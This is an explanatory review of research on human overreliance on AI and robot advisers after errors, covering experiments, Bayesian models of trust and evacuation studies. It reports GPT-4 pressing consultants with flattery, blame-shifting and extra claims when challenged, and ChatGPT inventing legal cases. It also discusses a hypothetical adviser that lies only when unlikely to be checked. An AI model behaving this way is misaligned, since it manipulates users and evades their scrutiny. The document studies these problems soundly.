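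Confident wording made people less likely to find fault. The researchers rewrote the arguments with either hedges such as "perhaps" or confident phrases such as "without doubt". Across all the arguments, including the sound ones, 50.4% of people reported an error in the hedged versions and 40.5% in the confident versions. Average trust was similar, at 2.56 and 2.70.

People who notice a flaw in the reasoning may still accept the answer, sometimes for good reason. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with either correct or flawed explanations. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with correct explanations and 86% of those with flawed ones. One flawed explanation placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that Miami is not on the West Coast. Anyone who knows where Miami is can accept that answer, so the 86%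 does not measure overreliance.

Participants accepted 96% of answers when the explanation ended with a sentence expressing certainty and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, a slightly larger difference than the flaws made.

### Having no answer to compare with

A reader can check an argument for contradictions. When an AI gives only an answer, her main sign of an error is that the answer conflicts with what she already thinks, and how reliable that sign is depends on how often she is right.

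Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person gets it right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that they agree is:

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If she is always right, she sees every error and agrees with the AI exactly as often as it is right. If she is guessing, *p* is 0.5 and she agrees with the AI half the time whatever its accuracy *q* is, so she can't tell a perfect AI from one that is always wrong.

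The 131 participants in Peters and Scharlau's image-classification experiment were between these extremes. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out, and others sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. When they worked alone, their average score corresponds to getting roughly 68% of the images right.

In a second session, they sorted the images again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third. In the middle third its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and in the last third it returned to 90%. By the formula above, someone who is right 68% of the time would agree with the AI on 64.4% of images when it is 90% accurate and on 53.6% when it is 60% accurate. If the AI's accuracy fell by 30 points, that person would see agreement fall by about 11 points.

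A participant would have had to track the AI's errors without feedback, since Peters and Scharlau describe feedback only for practice trials that came before any AI advice. People still caught some of the errors. When the advice contradicted the answer they had given alone, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong.

The researchers expected the run of bad advice to teach people to reject errors better afterwards, but performance in the last third only returned to its earlier level. The AI's advice was good again by then, so people had little reason to avoid it. The result is therefore weak evidence that they failed to learn from the errors, though there is no sign that they got better at spotting them.

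It is unclear whether participants' trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. Peters and Scharlau write in the abstract that trust rose and distrust fell, but they write the opposite in the results and conclusion. The signs of their published estimates fit the abstract, but the contradiction makes the ratings poor evidence in either direction.

The experiment also tested whether a warning would help. Before the second session, some participants read that the AI performed well and that they should use its advice. The others also read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, because human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's mistakes.

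The warning did not improve performance. People who read it benefited slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to be sure of. Only one of the experiment's four versions showed a benefit. A warning like this can make people more reluctant to accept advice, but it doesn't help them tell which advice is wrong.

In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, many people had no answer of their own. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer and did not have to give an answer before seeing the AI's.

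When accuracy wasn't rewarded, people without access to the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with access. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People without the AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with it declined 1% to 6%.

Someone who doesn't know what colour the uniform was cannot see that the AI's answer is wrong, but ignorance cannot explain the whole effect, because some people would have known. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without rewards, participants who saw it got 7% of the questions right, compared with 27% for participants who did not. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the wrong advice must have prevented about three-quarters of the correct answers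 that participants would otherwise have given.

Some of these people may have recalled the right answer and then dropped it. Others probably never tried to recall it, because an answer was already on the screen. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer reduces how much people feel they need to know before responding, but they did not test this against other explanations. Either way, most experiments on advice would miss part of the problem, because they make people answer before seeing the advice, which gives them something to compare it with.

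Seeing the AI's answer first also makes people's own confidence less useful for spotting errors. The volunteers in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment could use their confidence in place of feedback because they had judged each picture before any adviser spoke. Someone whose confidence comes from the AI's answer can't use it to tell that the answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time.

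These accuracy figures do not show how often AI misleads people in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked the questions to make their model fail, and stronger models often got most of them right. Rewards for accuracy raised the scores of people with the AI to between 14% and 17%, but people without it still got at least 27% right.

### Deciding when to check

People who don't know an answer can look it up, but first they have to decide that the AI's answer needs checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot, and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. After every question, participants had to identify the chatbot's answer, which made it hard to overlook. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

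Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI summary), while 63 never visited any. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, so its wrong answers did not seem to make people more suspicious than its right ones.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check the answers elsewhere. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Yazan and colleagues conclude that prior trust drives the decision to check. But they measured trust after the task, so checking could also have affected trust. Someone who checked all six answers and found several mistakes would have good reason to report less trust.

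Checking did not reliably expose the errors either. The number of ordinary websites that people visited was unrelated to their accuracy, though this may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many websites name Asian elephants, which was also the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm it. Searching would probably work better for errors that did not come from the web.

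People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who seek a second AI opinion may therefore be more accurate to begin with, rather than being helped by the opinion.

The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to a neutral chatbot and half to a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it was almost as large for right ones and narrowly missed significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree in general. When the chatbot was wrong, users of the warm version were not significantly less accurate than users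 of the neutral one, so it is unclear how much harm the extra agreement did.

Few people thought the chatbot's manner had influenced them. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust its answers, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a bad sign.

### Objecting to the answer

A user who suspects a mistake will often raise it with the AI. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The original study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, draws on all 4,339 of their prompts.

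When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics supporting it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with further arguments and attempts to build rapport. One apology blamed the user: "it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sometimes produced large amounts of unrequested analysis, which could push consultants to override their own expert judgment.

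A user who starts with one objection ends up with a page of new claims to check, which could undo the benefit of noticing the error. Randazzo believes that people are sometimes persuaded and sometimes just worn down.

The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how its replies affected the consultants. Walsh gives no figures for how many consultants changed their minds or ended up with a worse recommendation. Stephen Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If several brands were defensible choices, GPT-4 could reasonably defend its recommendation, and the consultants' objections did not necessarily expose an error.

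Other experiments have found that AI models give in too easily when challenged. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) disputed models' answers in several ways and counted how often the models changed them. Casual, confident insistence that the answer was wrong changed the most answers. But it was one of the worst methods for improving accuracy, because the models also abandoned correct answers. The net gain was 17.1%, compared with 24.6% when the model acted as a judge.

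In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in when users objected, and GPT-5 never did. If an AI gives in, the user has some evidence that it was wrong, but it may only have yielded to pressure. If it stands firm, she learns even less, unless she can check its reasons herself.

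## Can it be reasonable to keep following an adviser that has erred?

It can be reasonable to keep following an adviser that has erred if it is still more likely to be right than the person it advises. How many errors should change her mind depends on how much evidence she had to begin with, how good her own judgment is, and how hard it would be for her to check the advice.

### How many errors should it take?

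Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 90% of the time. How much an error should lower that estimate depends on how firmly she believes it. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of right and wrong answers. Beta(9,1) describes a belief as firm as if she had seen nine right answers and one wrong one. Beta(90,10) also gives an expected accuracy of 90%, but the belief is as firm as if she had seen a hundred answers.

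Each new right answer adds one to the first number, and each error adds one to the second. Starting from Beta(9,1), *k* errors in a row bring the expected accuracy down to:

$$\frac{9}{10+k}$$

| Errors in a row | Expected accuracy from Beta(9,1) | Expected accuracy from Beta(90,10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 69% | 87% |
| 10 | 45% | 82% |
| 29 | 23% | just under 70% |

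If she is right 70% of the time by herself, she should stop following the AI once its expected accuracy drops below 70%. That takes three errors in a row with a Beta(9,1) prior and 29 with a Beta(90,10) prior. Two people who see the same three errors can therefore reasonably differ on whether to keep following the AI.

An error should also change her estimate of the adviser's accuracy more than a success does. Starting from Beta(9,1), one error lowers the expected accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while one success raises it by less than 1, so losing trust faster than gaining it is not in itself a bias.

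In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four. A student who started with Beta(9,1), a 90% expectation worth ten observed answers, would still have expected the assistant to be right 9/14, or 64%, of the time, while her own answer to the last question would have been close to a guess. Anyone whose 90% expectation was worth more than five observed answers would still have expected the assistant to be right more than half the time. The researchers did not measure what students expected at the start, so we can say only that following the assistant could have been reasonable.

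Some people would do better to defer more, even after seeing an AI make mistakes. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 Berkeley students multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects, with advice from GPT-3.5 that some of them thought came from a human expert. The students saw the right answer after each question. On average, they moved their confidence 36.7% of the way towards the advised answer, but they would have scored best by always moving it 61% of the way. When students gave the advised answer a chance of 10% or less even after hearing the advice, it was right 42% of the time. The best shift would probably be larger for today's more accurate models.

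### Disagreements that nobody settles

A tally of errors is possible only if she finds out when the AI was wrong. Without feedback, she sees only that she and the AI disagree. On a question with two options, exactly one of them must then be right. If *c* is her chance of being right, *r* is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the chance that she is the one who is right is:

$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)r}$$

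Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and she will be right on 7 of those, or 21%. Those 7 include most of the AI's 10 errors, but she can't tell them from the 27 disagreements in which she is wrong, so she may mistake an AI error for her own. If she is instead right 95% of the time, she will be right in 68% of their disagreements.

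An unsettled disagreement should also barely change her opinion of the AI. If she is right 70% of the time and starts with a Beta(9,1) prior for the AI's accuracy, the disagreement lowers her estimate of that accuracy from 90% to 89%, whereas a confirmed error lowers it to 82%.

The formula requires her real accuracy, which may be lower than she thinks. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' confidence in the opening questionnaire averaged 64 out of 100, but only 49% of their answers were right. When someone with 49% accuracy disagrees with a 90% accurate AI, she has only about a 10% chance of being right.

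Even a large loss of trust may not change what a person should do. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers an AI that states how likely its answer is to be right, and represents distrust as shrinking the stated odds towards even. Suppose the AI gives odds of 9 to 1 for one answer, while the person's own evidence favours the other by 7 to 3. If she fully trusts the AI's odds, the combined odds are 27 to 7 for the AI's answer, a 79% chance that it is right. If she gives the AI half the weight, its odds shrink to 3 to 1 (the square root of 9), and the combined odds are 9 to 7. The AI's answer still has a 56% chance of being right, so she should still follow it.

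People who do not react to an AI at all may also be acting reasonably, since they have little reason to change their judgment when the AI agrees with them. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people's first judgments were right 61% of the time and the AI's recommendations 76%, and people left their judgment unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Two judges with those accuracies would agree 55.7% of the time if their errors were independent, and up to 85% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The 78.6% figure could therefore come from people who changed their minds only when the AI disagreed.

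Overlapping errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 90%, if their errors were independent, the user and the AI would both be wrong on 3 of the 66 questions on which they agree. If she shared seven of the AI's ten errors, they would both be wrong on 7 of 74, and she would disagree with the AI on only three of its errors.

### When checking costs more than it saves

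She could settle a disagreement by checking, but that takes time. Suppose a check takes $1 worth of her time and always reveals the truth, and a missed error costs $5. If the AI's error rate is *e*, a check saves 5*e* dollars on average, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 20%. At an error rate of 10%, she would lose 50 cents per check on average.

With a Beta(9,1) prior on the AI's accuracy, checking its answers becomes worth the cost after two errors in a row, and a person who is right 70% of the time on her own should stop following it after a third. With a Beta(90,10) prior, checking becomes worth the cost only after 13 errors in a row. If a missed error cost $50, checking would be worth the cost at any error rate above 2%, so she should have been checking from the start.

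This leaves out that checking also teaches her how reliable the AI is. Someone who never checks because she expects few errors won't find out if she is mistaken. For a person who will use the same AI many times, some checking is worthwhile even when the question at hand doesn't justify the effort.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people weigh benefits against drawbacks in this way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Across five studies, 731 people tried to pick the right exit from mazes with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Participants got feedback only in the practice rounds, which included AI errors.

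When participants saw only the AI's answer, they followed wrong answers more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. On the largest mazes, where highlighting the AI's proposed path saved people the most work, it reduced overreliance, but it made no clear difference on the smaller ones. A written list of turns, which was harder to check, reduced overreliance no more than giving no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after passing through a wall, which made the AI's mistakes obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

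The size of the reward also affected how often people followed wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 114 people earned either $0.50 or $0.01 for each correct answer, and they followed fewer wrong answers when the reward was larger. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, someone who always finds the right exit earns about 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate than someone who always accepts the AI's answer, and a fifth of a cent more at the lower rate. In most of the other studies, participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, so 10 cents was worth about 30 seconds of their time. Few people would think it worth solving a large maze for a fifth of a cent.

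These results suggest that people respond to benefits and drawbacks, but not that they balance them correctly. The results are also better at explaining why people miss errors than why they keep deferring after learning of one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to accept an answer they know is wrong, but someone can reject that answer and still trust the next one.

### Starting beliefs and slow learning

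The case for persistence so far depends on an assumed starting belief of Beta(90,10), which is reasonable for someone who has checked about a hundred similar answers. Someone who has read a hundred answers without checking them has much less evidence, however familiar the AI feels.

Starting beliefs also depend on temperament. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants estimated the AI's accuracy before seeing it attempt the task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate 8.4 points higher. Some of this may reflect useful experience with similar tools. But the same assistant answered only 30% of the grammar questions correctly, so general trust in automation was a poor guide to its accuracy.

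Even people with a sensible starting belief may learn too slowly. Participants in the same experiment updated their estimates by about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Firm starting beliefs don't justify such small updates, because the researchers accounted for how firm each participant's belief was. They inferred this by asking participants in advance what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong.

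Careless replies to the hypothetical questions could have made people seem to learn more slowly than they did, but the estimated speed stayed at about half when the researchers used other rules for handling implausible replies. At half speed, someone who started with Beta(9,1) would have to see nine errors in a row, instead of three, before her estimate fell below 70%.

### Errors that cluster by topic

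A user who keeps a single tally of an AI's right and wrong answers also treats it as equally reliable on every topic. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time on five topics and 50% of the time on a sixth, and she asks about all six equally often. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If she is right 70% of the time herself, she will keep following the AI on the sixth topic, where she should have relied on her own judgment from the start.

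Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that users meet an AI's weak spots more often than its average performance suggests. He compares the AI to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The pylons are questions the AI can answer. Between them it has to guess, and its errors are larger in wider gaps. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of her time on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would halve both averages, but she would still spend 80% of her time on the longer spans.

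The difference arises only if the average counts every gap equally. If someone tested the AI on a random sample of her own questions, the sample would already include long gaps in the right proportion. But she would still need to know which questions fall into them.

People do not usually judge everything an AI can do by one answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change it.

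The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This difference could be reasonable, since people with high expectations should react more to errors.

People often generalise from an AI's answers as they would from a person's, which can mislead them. In one example, Llama-2, an older model from Meta, answered an economics question correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. People who saw the economics answer became more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right.

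Vafa and colleagues also compared the predicted beliefs with the real performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who needed to be 99% sure. At the 99% threshold it scored 0.379 out of 1, against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is weak, since the gap is small and the beliefs came from a prediction model, not from people deciding whether to use each AI.

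Dreyfuss and Raux suggest why such mistaken generalisations can survive experience. When the share of people who failed a maths problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' expectations of success fell by 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, someone who reasons like this will use the AI either for everything or for nothing, even when dividing the work would be best.

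Most people did better than the model predicts. In the experiment with 60 rounds of feedback, 55% of participants with the humanlike AI and 73% of those with the "black box" ended up dividing the work the best way. One obstacle was that participants saw only their chosen solver's results, so anyone who always picked the AI never learned that humans were better at the easy problems. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

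### Advice that may be misleading on purpose

The case for patience is weakest when the adviser might be trying to mislead. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has instructed an AI to give only wrong answers, and that otherwise it is honest and right 90% of the time. An honest AI would make three errors in a row only once in a thousand tries. After seeing three, she should therefore think it 91% likely that the AI has instructions to mislead her, and give its next answer only an 8% chance of being right. With Beta(9,1) and no such suspicion, that chance was 69%.

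A fault or a bad software update could produce the same run of errors. Long before the 29th error in a row, someone with a Beta(90,10) prior should therefore start to doubt that the AI's error rate has stayed the same.

A misleading adviser might also avoid such runs. It could tell the truth when the user is likely to check and lie when she isn't, so even a long, accurate record would not protect her.

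Suspicion of this kind also weakens the defence of the students who followed an assistant after four confirmed errors, because they later rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions as about equally likely explanations. Those ratings were not exact probabilities. But if a student thought the assistant was equally likely to be honest or to have instructions to be wrong every time, and expected an honest assistant to be right 64% of the time, she should have given its fifth answer only a 32% chance of being right and would have done better to guess.

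## Do authority, prior commitment and workplace pressure keep people following?

People can keep following an adviser for reasons that have little to do with how accurate they think it is. They may treat it as an authority, feel committed to it because they chose it, or work under deadlines that leave no time for checking. Some experiments on authority used robots that had just made mistakes. Most research on commitment predates AI advisers, and much of the workplace evidence comes from court records and surveys.

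### Obedience to a person in charge

Stanley Milgram published the best-known experiment on obedience in 1963. He told 40 men that they were helping with research on punishment and memory. Each man tested a "learner" in another room and pressed a switch to give him an electric shock for every mistake. The learner was secretly working with Milgram and the shocks were fake, but the labels on the switches rose in steps of 15 volts to 450. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped responding. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Of the 40 men, 26 went on to the last switch.

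Milgram concluded that people in such a situation stop seeing themselves as responsible and act as instruments of the authority. In a later version, when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they believed in the scientific project. They point out that the bluntest order, "You have no other choice", was the least effective at getting people to continue. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that many participants doubted that the shocks were real. She and her colleagues later reported that people who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop.

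In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter never made a mistake in front of the participants. The experiments may therefore help explain why people follow instructions they dislike, but they don't show that people would follow an authority they had just watched fail.

### Following a robot after it went the wrong way

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing this. Participants, mostly college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment efficiently and the other half badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice.

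In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could go that way or leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before.

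The perfect score omits two participants who, according to Ubergizmo (2016), stayed in the room. Ubergizmo reports that the researchers recruited 30 people and excluded two others for unrelated reasons. Counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 followed the robot. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect of the robot's mistakes. If those mistakes had lowered the true rate of following to 80%, everyone in a group of 13 would still have followed it about one time in 18.

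The researchers tested more serious robot failures on 16 more people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists three conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot and a robot that gave incorrect guidance. According to Computerworld, five people saw the robot break down before the emergency, and all five still followed it. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Two of them went that way, and two stayed beside the robot instead of leaving.

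Government Technology reports that 33% to 80% of people kept following the robot when it made errors during the evacuation. The 33% matches two out of six people, and the 80% would be four of the five people with the immobilised robot. The percentages are only a rough guide because the groups were so small. But errors during the emergency made some people stop following, whereas the earlier errors had no visible effect.

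In the main experiment, following the robot may not have been a mistake. Smoke filled the hallway that led to the familiar door, so trying another exit was reasonable. The robot had been bad at finding a conference room, but participants might have assumed that somebody had programmed it more carefully for fires. The dark room is a better test of overreliance because people could see that the robot was pointing somewhere useless.

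### Was it authority, or something else?

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, and that people were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. Motherboard reports that several participants said in an exit survey that they had trusted the robot because of its emergency sign, which fits the idea that they saw it as an authority.

Other explanations are possible. Participants had little time to consider what they had seen earlier, and Wagner notes that they focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. They may have overlooked the alternative, much as busy operators overlook an automated system's failures. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists further possibilities the researchers raised: participants may have known they weren't in real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought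 they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. They may really have been trusting the researchers, as in Milgram's experiments.

The team had expected people to abandon the faulty robot, because that had happened in simulations. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports that even one mistake had caused a large loss of trust in their earlier experiments. Time pressure alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since some of their simulations also involved it. For instance, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an evacuation simulated in a virtual maze.

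*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger might make people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. This is hard to reconcile with the low realism scores, unless people reacted to the smoke and alarm first and became sceptical later.

A later virtual experiment had enough variation to show what an error changes. In Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a robot offered to lead people to an exit on the right, and some of them also saw a crowd running to the left. These were the shares who followed the robot:

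| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

The robot's mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points when it was the only guide, and by at least 33 points when people could follow the crowd instead. People may stop following an adviser after an error mainly when they have somebody else to follow. The pattern did not appear when the robot only pointed people towards a second robot, but at most 27% followed it in that case, so the share had little room to fall.

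*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a physical experiment in which nobody was running the other way. A smoke alarm was again used on unsuspecting participants, and about 95% of the 112 people followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. With so many people following robots in staged emergencies, an earlier mistake would have to be very memorable to change the result.

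People sometimes comply even when nothing is urgent. Wagner describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Interviewed afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The robot had not made any mistakes, so the result is evidence that people sometimes comply despite suspicion, but not that they forgive errors.

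### Advice on whether to fire a missile

Alan Wagner also worked on two experiments in which people made simulated decisions about drone strikes. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes the procedure. Participants saw eight photographs of targets in quick succession, each shown for less than a second and marked as an ally or an enemy. One target then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to remember whether it was an ally or an enemy and decide whether to fire.

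A robot then agreed or disagreed, for example by saying it thought the image had an ally symbol. Participants had two chances to change their answer, while the robot commented further but kept the same answer. The researchers had told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, but its advice was in fact random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final ones. People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, and felt more confident in it. A full-size humanlike android was only slightly more persuasive than box-shaped robots on a screen, so looking human was not the main reason the robots influenced people.

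The published figures are approximate and slightly inconsistent. If the robot disagreed half the time, and people changed their answers in two-thirds of those cases whether or not they had been right, accuracy would fall only to about 57%. For it to fall to 50%, the robot would have had to disagree about three-quarters of the time, or people would have had to give up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

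Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they had no confirmed errors to react to. The result resembles what Jones and colleagues found when they withheld the right answers. The main new finding from the drone experiments is that people deferred even when they seemed to care about the outcome. Before they started, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Their answers in interviews and surveys afterwards suggested that they had taken the decisions seriously.

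Deferring could have made sense for someone who thought the robot had seen the symbols better than she had, but the warning gave her no reason to think so.

### Commitment to an earlier choice

People may find it harder to abandon an adviser they chose than one whose advice they were given. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action *escalation of commitment*. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive allocating a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others read that a different executive had already chosen. All the students then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

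Students who had personally chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave the chosen division an average of $8 million to $10 million. Staw argued that this happened because people who feel responsible for a failure try to justify their original decision.

If escalation of commitment applies to advice, an error should lower reliance least among people who chose the adviser, and might even raise it. For example, a manager who persuaded her firm to buy an AI tool would defend it longer than a colleague who had no say in the purchase.

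In stepwise compliance, agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, some householders first answered a few questions about soap. About 53% of them later agreed to let a team of men into their home to list all their household products, compared with 22% of people who received only the larger request. The 15-volt steps in Milgram's experiment may have worked in a similar way, because each shock was only slightly stronger than the one the participant had just given.

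If people come to rely on an assistant in small steps, their reliance after an error should depend on how much of its advice they have already accepted. Someone who has let an assistant correct her spelling, then rewrite her paragraphs, then draft whole documents may not notice any point at which she should have started checking. Unlike escalation of commitment, this effect doesn't require a failure or a feeling of responsibility for it. It should weaken when a request is obviously a much bigger step than the one before.

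Applying either idea to AI advice relies largely on analogy. A direct test of escalation would let some people choose between two identical assistants, assign the same assistant to others, and show everyone the same errors. The experiments on AI errors described so far did not make that comparison.

Laboratory experiments also show little sign of escalating commitment. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students accepted fewer of the always-wrong assistant's answers over the first four conversations. But the researchers had assigned the assistant, and the students had given up nothing to follow it. In the betting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people saw the model's errors before they chose whether to rely on it, so they had no earlier choice to defend. Such experiments may therefore understate how long people stick with an AI they have paid for or recommended.

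People may also keep using a tool because they have spent months learning how it behaves. They know some of its typical mistakes and would have to start again with another tool, so staying with it may be sensible even if they would not choose it today.

### Who gets the blame?

An error can lower trust in one part of a team without affecting trust in another. Researchers at Colorado State University studied this with human experts whose mistakes an AI sometimes corrected. The AI never made a mistake, so the studies can't show how people respond to an AI's errors.

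In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the student selected an invalid course and the advisor didn't notice at first. The advisor then found the problem in a rule book or by asking an AI, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

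People still trusted the advisor less after an error and were less willing to use the advisor again. When there was no AI, average trust was 85 out of 100 without an error and 64 with one. When the advisor could consult an AI, the figures were 83 and 67. The drop looks slightly smaller with the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The advisor's errors did not significantly change people's ratings of the AI, even when the AI had just caught one.

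In a second study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician made either two errors or none, and again all the errors were corrected. When the researchers combined the results of both studies, they found that among the 219 people who saw an AI, the expert's errors significantly lowered all three ratings of trust in the expert but none of the ratings of trust in the AI.

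Kim and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the effect on the expert was larger, because they did not test the two effects against each other. It would also be odd for people to trust an AI less after it had been right, so it is more surprising that they didn't trust it more after it caught the errors. The researchers suggest that people hold the human they are dealing with responsible, but did not ask participants about this.

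People might do the same when a human passes on an AI's mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over. If a client blames her accountant for an AI's mistake, the AI may keep its good reputation. The accountant may also blame herself for not checking, and decide to use the tool more carefully instead of dropping it. The Colorado State studies did not test either possibility.

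### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts already assign blame this way, holding lawyers responsible for what they file even if software wrote it. In 2023, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The story drew worldwide coverage, but lawyers have kept filing invented cases.

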